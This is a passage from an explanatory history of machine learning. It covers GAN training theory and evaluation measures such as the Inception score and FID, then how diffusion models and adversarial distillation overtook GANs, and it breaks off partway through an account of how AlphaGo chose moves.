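Within a month of Goodfellow's tutorial, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gave a theoretical account of the instability, starting from the size of the generator's input. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 196,608 numbers can reach only a very thin part of the space of possible pictures, at most 100-dimensional. Real photographs probably also occupy a thin part of that space. Two such sets almost never coincide over any substantial region, just as two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points but share essentially none of their length.

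A perfect discriminator therefore exists, with D equal to 1 on essentially all real images and 0 on essentially all fakes. Its output is also constant around almost every image, so a small change to a fake doesn't alter its rating, and the generator gets no gradient. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the two sets are. This undermines the 2014 convergence proof, which requires an optimal discriminator, because the generator can learn nothing from one when the distributions are thin.

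Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were very good. After 4,000 updates, the gradient of the generator's original loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

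Goodfellow had argued that a strong discriminator was fine as long as the generator used the non-saturating loss, −log D. With that loss, Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and that the resulting updates noticeably worsened the images. They also proved that, at the optimal discriminator, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of

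KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 × JSD(p_g, p_data).

The first term penalises unrealistic images heavily and missing kinds of image (modes) lightly. The second has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. Arjovsky and Bottou took this to explain why GANs made good images but dropped modes. Their explanation is weaker than it looks, because the theorem assumes distributions with ordinary densities, which the rest of their paper argues GANs don't have. Goodfellow had also pointed out that GANs collapsed even when trained to minimise approximations of KL(p_data‖p_model), which penalises missing modes heavily.

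### The Wasserstein loss

In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Bottou proposed replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the difference between the two measures in one dimension, with all the real data at 0 and all the generated data at t.

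| Position t | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 2 to 1 halves the Wasserstein distance but leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence unchanged, so only the Wasserstein distance has a useful gradient.

Computing the distance directly is impractical for images, but a network can estimate it using an equivalent formula. This network, called the critic, replaces the discriminator and gives each image, instead of a probability, a score that can be any real number. Training maximises the average score of real images minus the average score of fakes, on the condition that the scores of any two images differ by no more than how far apart the images are. In the example with t above zero, the best critic is the score −x, so the difference between the averages is 0 − (−t) = t.

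The condition on the critic's slope is hard to enforce. Arjovsky and his co-authors clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at points between real and generated images. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the Wasserstein loss still does not make the game convex or rule out mode collapse, and that the network may not find the best critic.

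### Discriminators of limited size

The theory so far assumes a discriminator that can compute any function, but a smaller one can fail to detect that the generator's pictures are all identical. Suppose that each picture is a single brightness value, that real pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the generator always produces 0.5. Let the discriminator have two weights, a and b, and a logit of a + bx. As a function of x, log D curves downwards, so its average over the real pictures is never higher than its value at 0.5, their average brightness. The discriminator therefore can't do better than output ½ for every picture, which gives it a score of −log 4, the same as against a perfect generator. An unrestricted discriminator would score close to 0.

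In 2017, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that, against a discriminator with p weights, a generator can score almost as well as the true distribution by repeating a fixed set of images, and that the set needs to grow only slightly faster than p. The result also covers the Wasserstein loss. A good score against a finite discriminator therefore cannot prove that the generator has learned the whole distribution. The theorem doesn't show that training would find a generator that repeats images, or that anyone would notice the repetition, since the set for a discriminator with 20 million weights would contain many millions of images.

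### Convergence near the solution

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) asked in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* whether training at least reaches the solution when it starts nearby. In their test case, all the real data is at 0, the generator always outputs one number, θ, and the discriminator's logit is a straight line through zero with an adjustable slope. If θ is positive, the discriminator tilts to push it down towards 0. The slope keeps getting steeper as θ approaches 0, so θ overshoots. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the cycle repeats. Close to the solution, this setup matches the xy game up to a constant factor.

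With the non-saturating loss, this small system converges to its solution in the limit of tiny steps, but extremely slowly. The Wasserstein version fails because the best critic's slope has to jump from one extreme to the other when θ crosses zero, and a fixed number of critic updates per round can't track that jump.

What works is a penalty on the discriminator's slope itself. In the xy game, it changes the second update to

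new y = y + 0.1(x − y).

From (1, 1) the players now move to (0.9, 1) and then to (0.8, 0.99). The squared distance falls from 2 to 1.81 to about 1.62, and the path spirals inwards. For image GANs, the penalty is the average squared gradient of the discriminator with respect to the pixels. Mescheder and colleagues called it R₁ when computed on real images and R₂ when computed on fakes. The table shows which of the methods they compared always converge from a nearby start.

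| Method | Distributions with densities | Thin distributions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, no penalty | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | No | No |
| Wasserstein, slope kept near 1 | No | No |
| Noise added to the images | Yes | Yes |
| R₁ or R₂ | Yes | Yes |

The proof for R₁ and R₂ assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and that the steps are small enough. It also assumes that training starts "sufficiently close" to the solution, but doesn't specify how close.

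*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, January 2025) built on this proof in a system called R3GAN. R3GAN combines both penalties with a loss based on an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018). The discriminator scores each fake relative to a real image instead of on its own. Under the usual loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its fakes just past one boundary, possibly to the same place. Comparing the fakes with many different real images keeps a boundary near each real image. Earlier work had shown that the relativistic loss has no local minima in which the generator misses modes, but Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on it can still fail to converge. They also proved that adding either R₁ or R₂ makes gradient descent converge if it starts near the equilibrium.

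Their own experiment shows the limits of that guarantee. They trained small networks on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With R₁ alone, training quickly diverged under both the usual loss and the relativistic one, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this for the relativistic loss. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds under the usual loss and all of them under the relativistic loss. Huang and colleagues explained that a network early in training is very unlikely to be near the solution, and that a penalty on real images alone does little to control the discriminator's gradients on fakes.

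### From idealised games to trained networks

One counterexample with two adjustable numbers refutes the claim that GAN training always converges, but it doesn't establish that any particular large network will fail. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had successfully used the Wasserstein loss with a slope penalty, even though it fails on their test case, and that some GANs might have stable solutions without any penalty.

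A local convergence proof shows that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution, but not that training will get that close from elsewhere. Proofs that cover distant starting points need stronger assumptions. *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021) describes one such approach, which requires the game to be monotone. Roughly, this means that very small updates never move two starting points further apart. The xy game barely meets this condition, and there is no general reason to expect two deep networks to meet it.

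The theory has been more useful as a source of methods to try. The slope penalties came from analysing tiny games. In Mescheder and colleagues' experiments, one of these penalties, R₁, allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while training without a penalty quickly collapsed. But they could check convergence properly only on two-dimensional data, because they had no reliable measure of non-convergence on images.

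## How large a step GANs were in image generation

It is also hard to tell how much GANs improved on earlier generative models without a reliable measure of image quality. Unlike a classifier, a generator has no error rate on a hidden test set, so researchers estimated probabilities, asked people to judge the images, or scored them with another network. All three methods can give a bad generator a high score.

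### The first results

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on three collections of small images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10, which holds colour pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels on a side. Because a GAN gives no probability for an image, they estimated one from its samples using a Parzen window. They placed a small bell curve on each generated picture, added up the curves to get a density, and averaged the logarithm of that density over the test images. A higher average means the generated pictures lie closer to the test images.

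| Model | MNIST digits | Toronto faces |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 |
| GAN | 225 | 2057 |

The GAN scored highest on digits and second highest on faces, where it trailed the leader by 53, about as much as the statistical error. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned that the method used to estimate these scores had fairly high variance and worked badly for data with many dimensions, but they used it because they knew of nothing better.

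The estimate turned out to be even less informative than that. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviews work by Lucas Theis and colleagues, who found that Parzen windows needed an enormous number of samples to get close to the true value, even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels. They also showed that a high likelihood doesn't imply good pictures. If a model with a true log-likelihood of 225 had its output replaced with noise 99% of the time, each test image would still be at least a hundredth as probable as before, so the average log-likelihood would drop by at most log 100, or about 4.6. The new model would score at least 220, still above the runner-up's 214, although 99 of every 100 pictures it made would be noise. Conversely, a model that stores the training images and returns them with a tiny amount of noise makes excellent pictures but has a terrible likelihood.

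Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of their images that "we make no claim that these samples are better" than those of existing methods, only that they were at least competitive. They pointed out that the samples were random draws, printed beside the nearest training image to show that the network had not memorised it. Most papers of the time showed more flattering images, such as averages computed from the hidden units. The first GAN paper, published in 2014, therefore introduced a new way of training a generator but no jump in capability, since it worked about as well as the old ways.

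### What people could tell apart

The jump, if there was one, came over the next two years. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) split image generation into stages. Shrinking a photograph by half loses detail, which is the difference between the original and the small version enlarged again. In a one-dimensional example, the four pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 shrink to the averages 0.3 and 0.8. Enlarging those gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, so the missing detail is −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The system, LAPGAN, used a separate GAN for each image size. The first generated a picture of 8 by 8 pixels, and each later one received an enlarged picture and generated the detail to add to it.

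To test the results, the researchers recruited 15 volunteers and collected about 10,000 judgements. Each volunteer saw one picture at a time, for 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, and clicked to say whether it was real or generated. The real pictures came from CIFAR-10, and the generated ones came from a GAN of the 2014 type and two versions of LAPGAN.

| Source of the picture | Share that volunteers took for real |
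|---|---|
| 2014 GAN | 10% or less |
| LAPGAN, told which class to draw | About 40% |
| Real photographs | Over 90% |

That is a large gain in a year, for pictures of about a thousand pixels that people saw for two seconds at most. But the experiment included no generative models other than GANs. Denton and colleagues gave only their own opinion that LAPGAN's samples compared favourably with those from other kinds of model, including a diffusion model that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

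LAPGAN also produced scenes of 64 by 64 pixels, such as towers and church fronts, which the team believed were more complex than any earlier generated samples. Each scene started from a real photograph shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, so the overall arrangement of light and colour came from the photograph. On another dataset, with pictures 96 pixels on a side, the samples were sharp but showed no clear object shapes.

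In 2016, Salimans and colleagues moved the test to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked workers to tell real images from generated ones. On MNIST digits, the workers were right 52.4% of the time over 2,000 votes. Guessing would give 50%, give or take about 2.2 points, so they did only just better than chance. No generative model had come closer to complete success, though MNIST digits are simple images, with only a few white strokes on black.

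On CIFAR-10 the workers were right 78.7% of the time. The researchers tried the task themselves and scored above 95%. They suspected that the workers didn't know the dataset or weren't trying very hard. They also found that results changed drastically when they told workers about their mistakes, because people soon learned what to look for. The 21.3% human error rate therefore depends on the judges as much as on the images. It also can't be ranked against LAPGAN's 40%, because the LAPGAN volunteers saw each picture only briefly. Volunteers who accept 40% of fakes and 90% of real pictures would be right 75% of the time on an even mix, but the difference in viewing time means that this lower score doesn't show that LAPGAN's images were more convincing than the newer system's.

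The hardest test was ImageNet. Salimans's team trained on all 1,000 categories at 128 by 128 pixels, a combination they believed nobody had published before. The standard GAN design produced patches of plausible colour and texture but no objects, while theirs produced animals with fur, eyes and noses but the wrong anatomy.

A person looking at one picture at a time also can't tell whether a generator keeps making the same ones. In 2017, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how varied a GAN's outputs were. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of a little more than √N of them will probably contain a repeat. Borji reports that samples of about 400 faces from a standard GAN contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. By that estimate, the generator had not collapsed to a few images, but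 it could make fewer distinct faces than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set.

### The Inception score and FID

People are slow and inconsistent judges, so Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic one. They ran each generated image x through Inception, a network already trained to label ImageNet photographs, which gives a probability p(y|x) for every label y. For a recognisable object, nearly all the probability should fall on one label. For a varied set of images, the average of these distributions, p(y), should be spread over many labels. The Inception score combines the two:

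IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x)‖p(y))]).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is the average over generated images. A higher score is better.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the classifier has only two labels. If a generator makes clear pictures, half of each animal, each picture gets probability 1 for its own label, and each label's probability averages ½ across the pictures. The divergence is 1 × log(1/½) = log 2 for every picture, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2, the highest possible with two labels. If the pictures are less clear and the classifier gives the right animal a probability of only 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.368, and the score falls to 1.44. If the generator makes only cats, p(y|x) equals p(y), so the divergence is 0 and the score is 1, the lowest possible.

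The formula doesn't use real images. In this example, 80% of real pictures are cats, so a perfect generator would also make 80% cats. Its divergence is log(1/0.8) for a cat and log(1/0.2) for a dog, with a weighted average of about 0.50, so it scores 1.65, lower than the generator that makes too many dogs. A program that stored one good picture of each animal and alternated between them would also get the maximum score of 2. Borji lists both weaknesses, along with a bias towards recognisable objects, which arises because Inception was trained on a dataset of objects.

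Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced a measure in 2017 that does use real images, the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. It takes the outputs of one of Inception's hidden layers, for real and for generated images, and compares the two clouds of points by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose that feature is the classifier's probability of "cat", and that it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 over clear real pictures. If half of a generator's pictures are cats, giving a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its FID is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10.

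| Generator | Inception score (higher is better) | One-feature FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures, 80% cats, as in the data | 1.65 | 0 |
| Clear pictures, half cats | 2 | 0.10 |
| Clear pictures, only cats | 1 | 0.20 |
| Blurs that could be either animal | 1 | 0.25 |

FID ranks the perfect generator first. It assumes that means and covariances describe the clouds of image features well enough, and a generator that had memorised its whole training set would score very well. But Borji found FID more robust than the Inception score, and it detected generators that made only one image per class.

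Both measures are safer for checking a generator than for training one. Salimans and his co-authors warned that optimising the Inception score directly would produce adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies. The score is high whenever Inception labels each image confidently and the labels are spread evenly over the classes. Backpropagation through Inception shows which pixel changes make it more confident, and many of those changes look meaningless to a person. A GAN's discriminator would learn to reject such patterns once the generator began to use them, but Inception stays fixed, so the generator could keep exploiting its mistakes throughout training.

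Using the score only to select finished samples did no such harm. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of their CIFAR-10 samples by Inception score, the workers' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, so the higher-scoring pictures were harder to identify as generated. The score matched people's judgments of pictures from a generator trained independently of it, but the same match isn't guaranteed for pictures that a network finds by searching for high scores.

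### Pictures on request

A plain GAN generates images from random noise, so the user cannot choose what they show. The 2014 paper had described a straightforward extension that allows this choice, which is to give both networks a description of the desired image. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, did this with sentences such as "this small bird has a short, pointy orange beak and white belly". They used 11,788 photographs of birds and 8,189 of flowers, each with five written captions, and generated images of 64 by 64 pixels.

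A discriminator can accept any of the countless pictures that fit a sentence, provided that it learns to check the sentence as well as the picture. In the simplest set-up it sees only real pictures with the right caption and fakes with any caption, so it can succeed by spotting fakes and ignoring the words. Reed and colleagues therefore added real pictures with the wrong caption, which the discriminator also had to reject. If s_r, s_w and s_f are its outputs for a real picture with the right caption, a real picture with a wrong one, and a fake, training raises

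log s_r + ½[log(1 − s_w) + log(1 − s_f)].

The second term can rise only if the discriminator compares the picture with the text, and the generator then learns from that comparison through the gradient. The team also trained the generator on points halfway between the numerical codes of two captions, which required no new captions. They tested the system on species it had never seen, having held back 50 of the 200 kinds of bird and 20 of the 102 kinds of flower from training.

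Reed's group said that many of its results were visually plausible but that the general problem was far from solved. In competing work outside the GAN literature, Elman Mansimov and colleagues had generated images from captions with a kind of variational autoencoder that built up each image in several steps. Their pictures were less realistic than those of Reed's group, but the system could attempt captions on a much wider range of subjects than birds and flowers, including ones that nobody was likely to have written, such as "a stop sign is flying in blue skies".

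Other groups used a picture as the input. In late 2016 Phillip Isola and colleagues trained GANs to turn one kind of image into another at 256 by 256 pixels, such as an outline drawing of a shoe into a photograph of one. To check whether the output matched the input, they generated photographs of street scenes from maps that marked which regions were road, car or building. They then ran a network that draws such maps from photographs and compared its maps with the originals. This tests whether the picture shows the right things in the right places, which neither the Inception score nor FID does.

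The same year, Christian Ledig and colleagues used a GAN to enlarge photographs fourfold in each direction, turning each pixel into sixteen. These two tasks allowed much larger pictures than generation from noise did, because the input already contained the layout. The network supplied the texture, which could look convincing without matching the real scene.

### What was new by the end of 2016

GANs stood out in 2016 partly because they made sharp pictures in a single pass. Autoregressive models made equally sharp pictures but more slowly, while variational autoencoders were as fast and easier to train but made blurrier ones. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, still described the three as competing approaches, each with significant weaknesses. For GANs, they listed low resolution, limited variation and unstable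 training. Hybrids of the three had so far produced worse images than GANs.

GANs also learned useful features from unlabelled pictures. To tell real images from fakes, the discriminator has to find features of real images, and those features turned out to be useful for other purposes. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala published DCGAN, a convolutional design that trained much more reliably than the original GAN and became the usual starting point for later work. They trained it on ImageNet pictures without the labels, then used the discriminator's features to train a simple linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Borji reports an accuracy of 82.8%, as good as or better than several methods trained directly on CIFAR-10.

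Salimans and colleagues combined the two jobs in a discriminator for CIFAR-10 that had eleven outputs instead of one, ten for the kinds of object and one for "generated". It learned which object was which from labelled photographs. For an unlabelled photograph, it was trained only to choose any of the ten object outputs, and for a generated image, to choose the eleventh. The table compares its test error with that of the best other method they listed for the same number of labels.

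| Task | Labelled examples | GAN | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 0.93% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Street-view house numbers | 1,000 | 8.1% | 16.6% |

On digits and CIFAR-10, the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between runs, but on house numbers the GAN halved the error. The method performed poorly when labels were very scarce. With 20 labelled digits, two for each numeral, it misclassified nearly 17% of the test set.

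No single version of the GAN produced both the good classifiers and the good pictures, since the classifiers came from feature matching and the pictures from minibatch discrimination. The best images also came from GANs trained with labels. Teaching the discriminator the classes made the pictures look better to people, and Salimans's team guessed that this was because human vision pays most attention to whatever identifies an object. In a comparison that Karras and colleagues published, the team's CIFAR-10 images had an Inception score of 8.09 with labels and 6.86 without.

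This evidence supports the claim that GANs had brought a step in capability by 2016 for images of about 32 to 64 pixels on a side and for narrow subjects. The comparison with other kinds of model rested mainly on researchers' impressions of sample images, since nobody had asked the same judges to rate images from both GANs and their rivals.

### From thumbnails to faces

The case was much easier to make a year later, when Karras's team at the chip maker Nvidia generated faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about a thousand times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. Large images are hard for a GAN because the extra detail makes fakes easier to detect, and the generator learns little from a discriminator that detects every fake. The team began by training both networks on pictures of 4 by 4 pixels. Once training had settled, they gradually faded in new layers that doubled the resolution, and they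 repeated this until they reached full size. The networks learned the broad shape of a face from tiny pictures and then only had to learn the finer detail.

The method resembles LAPGAN, but it grows one pair of networks instead of using a separate pair for each image size. It also saved time, because small images take less computation to process. The final run took four days on eight graphics processors. The team estimated that training on the same number of images without the gradual growth would have taken over five times as long.

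On CIFAR-10, Karras and colleagues' best run without labels had an Inception score of 8.80, compared with the previous record of 7.90. Ten runs from different starting points averaged 8.56, which they called arguably the more meaningful figure because a single run can score well by luck.

Much of the quality of the faces came from the data. The team started with 202,599 photographs of celebrities, cleaned and enlarged them with two other networks, one of them a GAN similar to Ledig's, then aligned them by the positions of the eyes and mouth and kept the 30,000 sharpest. Less uniform subjects gave worse results. The team trained a separate network for each of 30 categories, including bedrooms and dogs, at 256 by 256 pixels, and some categories worked better than others. They wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism". The networks bent objects that should have been straight, and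 the fine texture needed work. For faces, they thought that convincing realism might be within reach.

In December 2018 Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila published StyleGAN, which passed the noise through a small extra network and used the result to adjust every layer of the generator. Early layers controlled features such as pose and face shape, and late ones controlled colouring and fine texture, so a user could change one set without much affecting the other. Its faces looked real enough at full size to deceive ordinary viewers. Four years earlier, GANs had produced grey faces the size of a thumbnail. That was fast progress, though faces remained their best subject throughout.

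### How diffusion models overtook GANs

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, had existed since 2015 and attracted far less attention. During training, the program mixes a real image with random noise. In a simple version described by Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, the mixture at noise level t is

x_t = (1 − t) × image + t × noise,

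so t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is pure noise. A single network receives x_t and t and learns, by ordinary squared error, to predict the noise minus the image. With that prediction one can work out an estimate of the clean image. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a little way towards the estimate.

Squared error, the loss that gave grey for a pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), also gives grey here at first, because the best estimate from pure noise is 0.5. But the program takes only a small step towards grey and then makes a new estimate. If the pixel has the value 0.6 halfway through, at t = 0.5, the noise must have been 0.2 if the original was white and 1.2 if it was black. Under a standard normal distribution, the first is about twice as likely, so the best estimate is now 0.67. If the pixel is at 0.7 when t = 0.2, the noise would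 have been −0.5 for white and 3.5 for black, and the estimate is 0.998. As the noise goes down, the estimate moves from grey to one of the two possibilities, so the final picture is sharp.

Diffusion models produce sharp images by minimizing a single loss, with no opponent and no equilibrium to find. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Their models had a better FID than the best GAN on ImageNet, a varied dataset on which GANs had struggled, and covered more of the range of images in the data. This fits the tendency to drop modes that GANs had shown from the start, since dropping modes does more damage on a dataset with a thousand kinds of object than on one of aligned faces.

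Systems that generate pictures from text soon moved to diffusion and have mostly stayed with it. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces current image generators to diffusion, flow matching (the version of diffusion that uses the simple mixture above) and models that handle images and text together. Reed's problem of drawing a bird from a description is now routine for these systems. They also follow long instructions and write legible text inside the picture, but they still fail at tasks such as reassembling a jigsaw.

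GANs' one remaining advantage over diffusion models was speed. Peng's group says a diffusion model usually needs tens to hundreds of passes through a large network to produce a sample, while a GAN needs one.

### Adversarial losses in one-step generators

Researchers have tried to regain the speed of GANs by distillation, in which a one-step "student" model learns to do the work of a many-step diffusion model. A one-step student trained with squared error would produce only grey images. Training it with a discriminator avoids this, and distillation is now the main use of adversarial training in image generation. GANs trained from scratch have become unusual, though Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their R3GAN compared favourably with diffusion models on standard datasets.

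Most distillation methods combine the adversarial loss with other losses, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) uses only the adversarial loss. The student starts as a copy of its teacher, SDXL, an open text-to-image diffusion model. It then trains against 500,000 real captioned images without using the teacher again. The discriminator processes each picture with a large vision network whose weights stay fixed, and it checks the picture against the individual words of the caption. The table gives some of the results, including HPSv2, an automatic score meant to predict which pictures people prefer (higher is better).

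| Model | Passes | Losses in distillation | FID | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, the teacher | Many | None | 19.29 | 28.33 |
| Hyper-SDXL | 1 | Adversarial and three others | 33.66 | 29.97 |
| DMD2 | 1 | Adversarial and score | 19.01 | 28.36 |
| SiDA | 1 | Adversarial and score | 15.23 | 27.80 |
| ROAD | 1 | Adversarial only | 11.03 | 28.58 |

The student scores much better than its teacher on FID, which measures how closely images resemble a set of real photographs. The student was trained for little besides that resemblance, so its better score is not very surprising. Hyper-SDXL has the worst FID in the table but the best predicted preference, so the two measures can rank the same model very differently. Wu and colleagues consider FID increasingly insufficient for current systems, whose remaining errors involve space, physics and consistency more than realism.

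Li and colleagues also distilled a newer model, SD3.5-M, and compared the result with rivals that take four steps. One of these, SiD-DiT, uses no adversarial loss. ROAD, which takes one step, did better on resemblance to photographs, with an FID of 13.73 against SiD-DiT's 22.02 (lower is better). It did worse on predicted human preference, with an HPSv2 score of 28.85 against 29.36.

The old instability remains. When Li's team used an ordinary Transformer, the network design behind most language models, as the discriminator, training collapsed until they limited how sharply the discriminator's output could change. Even then, the images improved for a while and then slowly got worse. The team traced this decline to a random scrambling of the features that the discriminator receives. Other researchers had set the scrambling once at the start and left it unchanged, and the two networks gradually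 adapted to its blind spots. Redrawing it every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08.

The main alternative to a discriminator is score distillation. A score, in this sense, is the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which an image should change to become more probable. The teacher supplies the score of real images. A second diffusion network, trained on the student's output, supplies the score of the fakes, and the student changes its pictures in the direction of the difference. Peng and colleagues point out that a discriminator computes the same thing. The best discriminator's logit is the logarithm of p_data/p_g, so the gradient of the logit is

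∇log p_data(x) − ∇log p_g(x).

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and the fakes follow the same curve centred on 3. At x, the score of the real data is −x and the score of the fakes is −(x − 3). The first minus the second is −3 everywhere, so moving each fake by this difference shifts the fakes' curve onto the real one.

In practice both quantities are estimates, and they become unreliable at different noise levels. Both methods add noise to the student's pictures before judging them. With a lot of noise, a discriminator can't tell real pictures from generated ones. With very little, it can pick out trivial flaws or memorise the real examples, and the student ends up producing only a few different pictures. Score distillation guides the student well at high noise but gives a weak, unreliable signal at low noise. Peng's team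 tested each method alone on one-step ImageNet generation at 256 by 256 pixels, using the best noise range for each. The adversarial loss reached an FID of 2.31 and the score loss 2.18. Their full system, which uses both and steers each towards the noise levels where it works, reached 1.39, though its other improvements may account for part of the gain.

So a one-step generator doesn't need an adversarial loss, and at its best the score loss did slightly better alone. Consistency models have no opposing network. They train a network to give the same final image from every point along the path from noise to picture. Score distillation, like a GAN, has to train a second network on the student's changing output, which is what Goodfellow's friends objected to in 2014. That second network is as large as the diffusion model itself. A discriminator can be much smaller, which is partly why Li's group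 reached DMD2's best FID on SDXL in about a ninth of its training time.

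## AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and the trend behind it

Progress in Go is easier to measure than progress in image generation. The rules determine who wins, so Go needs no equivalent of the Inception score, and programs have played rated games against people for years. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 was probably the least ambiguous result of the year, but people who followed the field still disagreed about how sudden it was and what it implied for other kinds of AI.

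### Why Go resists exhaustive search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program that could follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game would play perfectly, but there are far too many sequences. Goodfellow told Conn that a chess player has about thirty possible moves per turn and a Go player has hundreds, and that Go games last longer. Looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million sequences if there are 30 possible moves per turn, and about 244 trillion if there are 250.

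Chess programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. They look a limited number of moves ahead and judge the resulting position with a formula that depends heavily on the count of remaining pieces. Go programmers had no comparable formula, because all stones are alike and the fate of a group can depend on stones across the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, attributed Go's difficulty to its enormous search space and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves.

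The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many fast, partly random games from a given position to the end and counted the wins, playing more games from the moves that were doing well. This avoided the need for a formula to evaluate positions, but random games are a crude guide to what strong players would do.

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo added neural networks that narrowed the choice of moves and judged positions. Its policy network took a board position and gave a probability for every possible move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server, adjusting the weights to make the human moves as probable as possible. According to *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, this took four weeks on 50 graphics processors. The trained network predicted the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen,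 against 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind also built a much simpler policy that was right only 24% of the time but chose a move in two microseconds instead of three milliseconds.

Next, the team copied the policy network and trained the copy by self-play against its own earlier versions. Training raised the probability of every move the copy made in games it won and lowered it for every move in games it lost. Over thousands of games, this favours good moves over bad ones. If the network plays a move in 1,000 games and wins 550 of them, training raises that move's probability 550 times and lowers it 450 times, so the move becomes more likely overall. After a week of training on 50 processors, the copy beat the original imitation-trained network in 80% of games. According to the slides, its strength without any search was about 3 dan amateur. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner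 up to 7 dan, with a separate scale for professionals above that, so the network played at about the level of a good club player.

A third network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but it largely memorised their results, because positions from the same game look alike and share an outcome. The team then had the practised network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. Training minimised squared error, which leads to the same averaging that blurs pictures, but here the program needs an average. If 60% of games from similar positions end in a win, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 0.6.

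### How AlphaGo chose a move

The tree search combined these parts. For each candidate move, the program kept the average result so far, Q, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It also kept the number of times it had tried the move, N, and the policy network's probability for it, P. At each step it tried the move with the highest value of

Q + P/(1 + N).

This formula is slightly simplified. The second term favours moves that a strong human would consider, and it shrinks for each move as the program examines that move. When the program reached a new position, it took the value network's estimate, played one fast game to the end with the simple policy, and averaged the estimate with the game's result.

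Suppose P is 0.5 for move A, 0.3 for move B and 0.01 for move C, and the program has not yet tried any of them.

| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value network | Fast game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
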